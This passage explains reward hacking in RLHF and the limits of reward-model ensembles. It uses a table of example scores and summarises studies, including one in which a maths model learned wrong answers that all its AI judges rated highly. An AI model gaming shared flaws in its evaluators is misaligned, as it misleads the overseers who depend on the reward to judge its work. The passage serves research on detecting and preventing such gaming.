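| Good answer | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 | 6 |
| Exploits a flaw in model 1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 6.3 | 4 | 4 |
| Exploits a flaw in all three | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 4 |

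A chatbot trained on reward model 1 alone would learn to exploit that model's flaw. In this case, averaging the scores reduces the false advantage but doesn't remove it, while taking the lowest score does. Neither method catches the third answer, and a penalty for disagreement wouldn't either, because the three reward models agree perfectly on it.

Two studies from 2023 established both the benefit and this limit. According to the summary in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Coste, Anwar and colleagues found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that cautious ways of combining scores can greatly reduce overoptimization, particularly when the preference labels contain errors. This fits the theory, since random label errors can push each reward model in a different direction.

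Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?*, compared two ways of varying the reward models in an ensemble. A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a large body of text, which the developer then fine-tunes on people's preferences. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalized better than ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. But even the separately pretrained ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members shared some failures.

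Disagreement within an ensemble can also be a poor predictor of error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement among reward models was only weakly related to their actual errors. They attributed this partly to the models all being derived from the same language model. Using disagreement to choose which answers people should label next worked no better than choosing at random.

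Later work has reduced the computing that ensembles need without solving the problem of shared errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs in which the reward models share most of their network and differ only in a final layer or a small set of added parameters. In one comparison, members with their own added parameters resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in the final layer. Sharing more of the network saves computing, but it probably makes the members share more errors.

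*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models in an ensemble have no bias in common, the quality of the resulting chatbot approaches the best achievable as the ensemble grows. The remaining gap shrinks with the square root of the number of reward models, so halving it takes four times as many. Developers often fine-tune all the reward models from one language model, which tends to give them the same biases, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

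*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems, using the judgements of several AI models as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single judge. The model seems to have found wrong answers that all the judges rated highly.

The researchers could see the decline only because the problems had known answers. For most chatbot answers, people have to do the checking. Training can move the chatbot towards answers unlike any that people have rated, so the developer needs new ratings of the answers it produces after training, from people whose labels did not train the reward models. These ratings are needed even if a reward model predicted new people's preferences before that training started, as InstructGPT's did.
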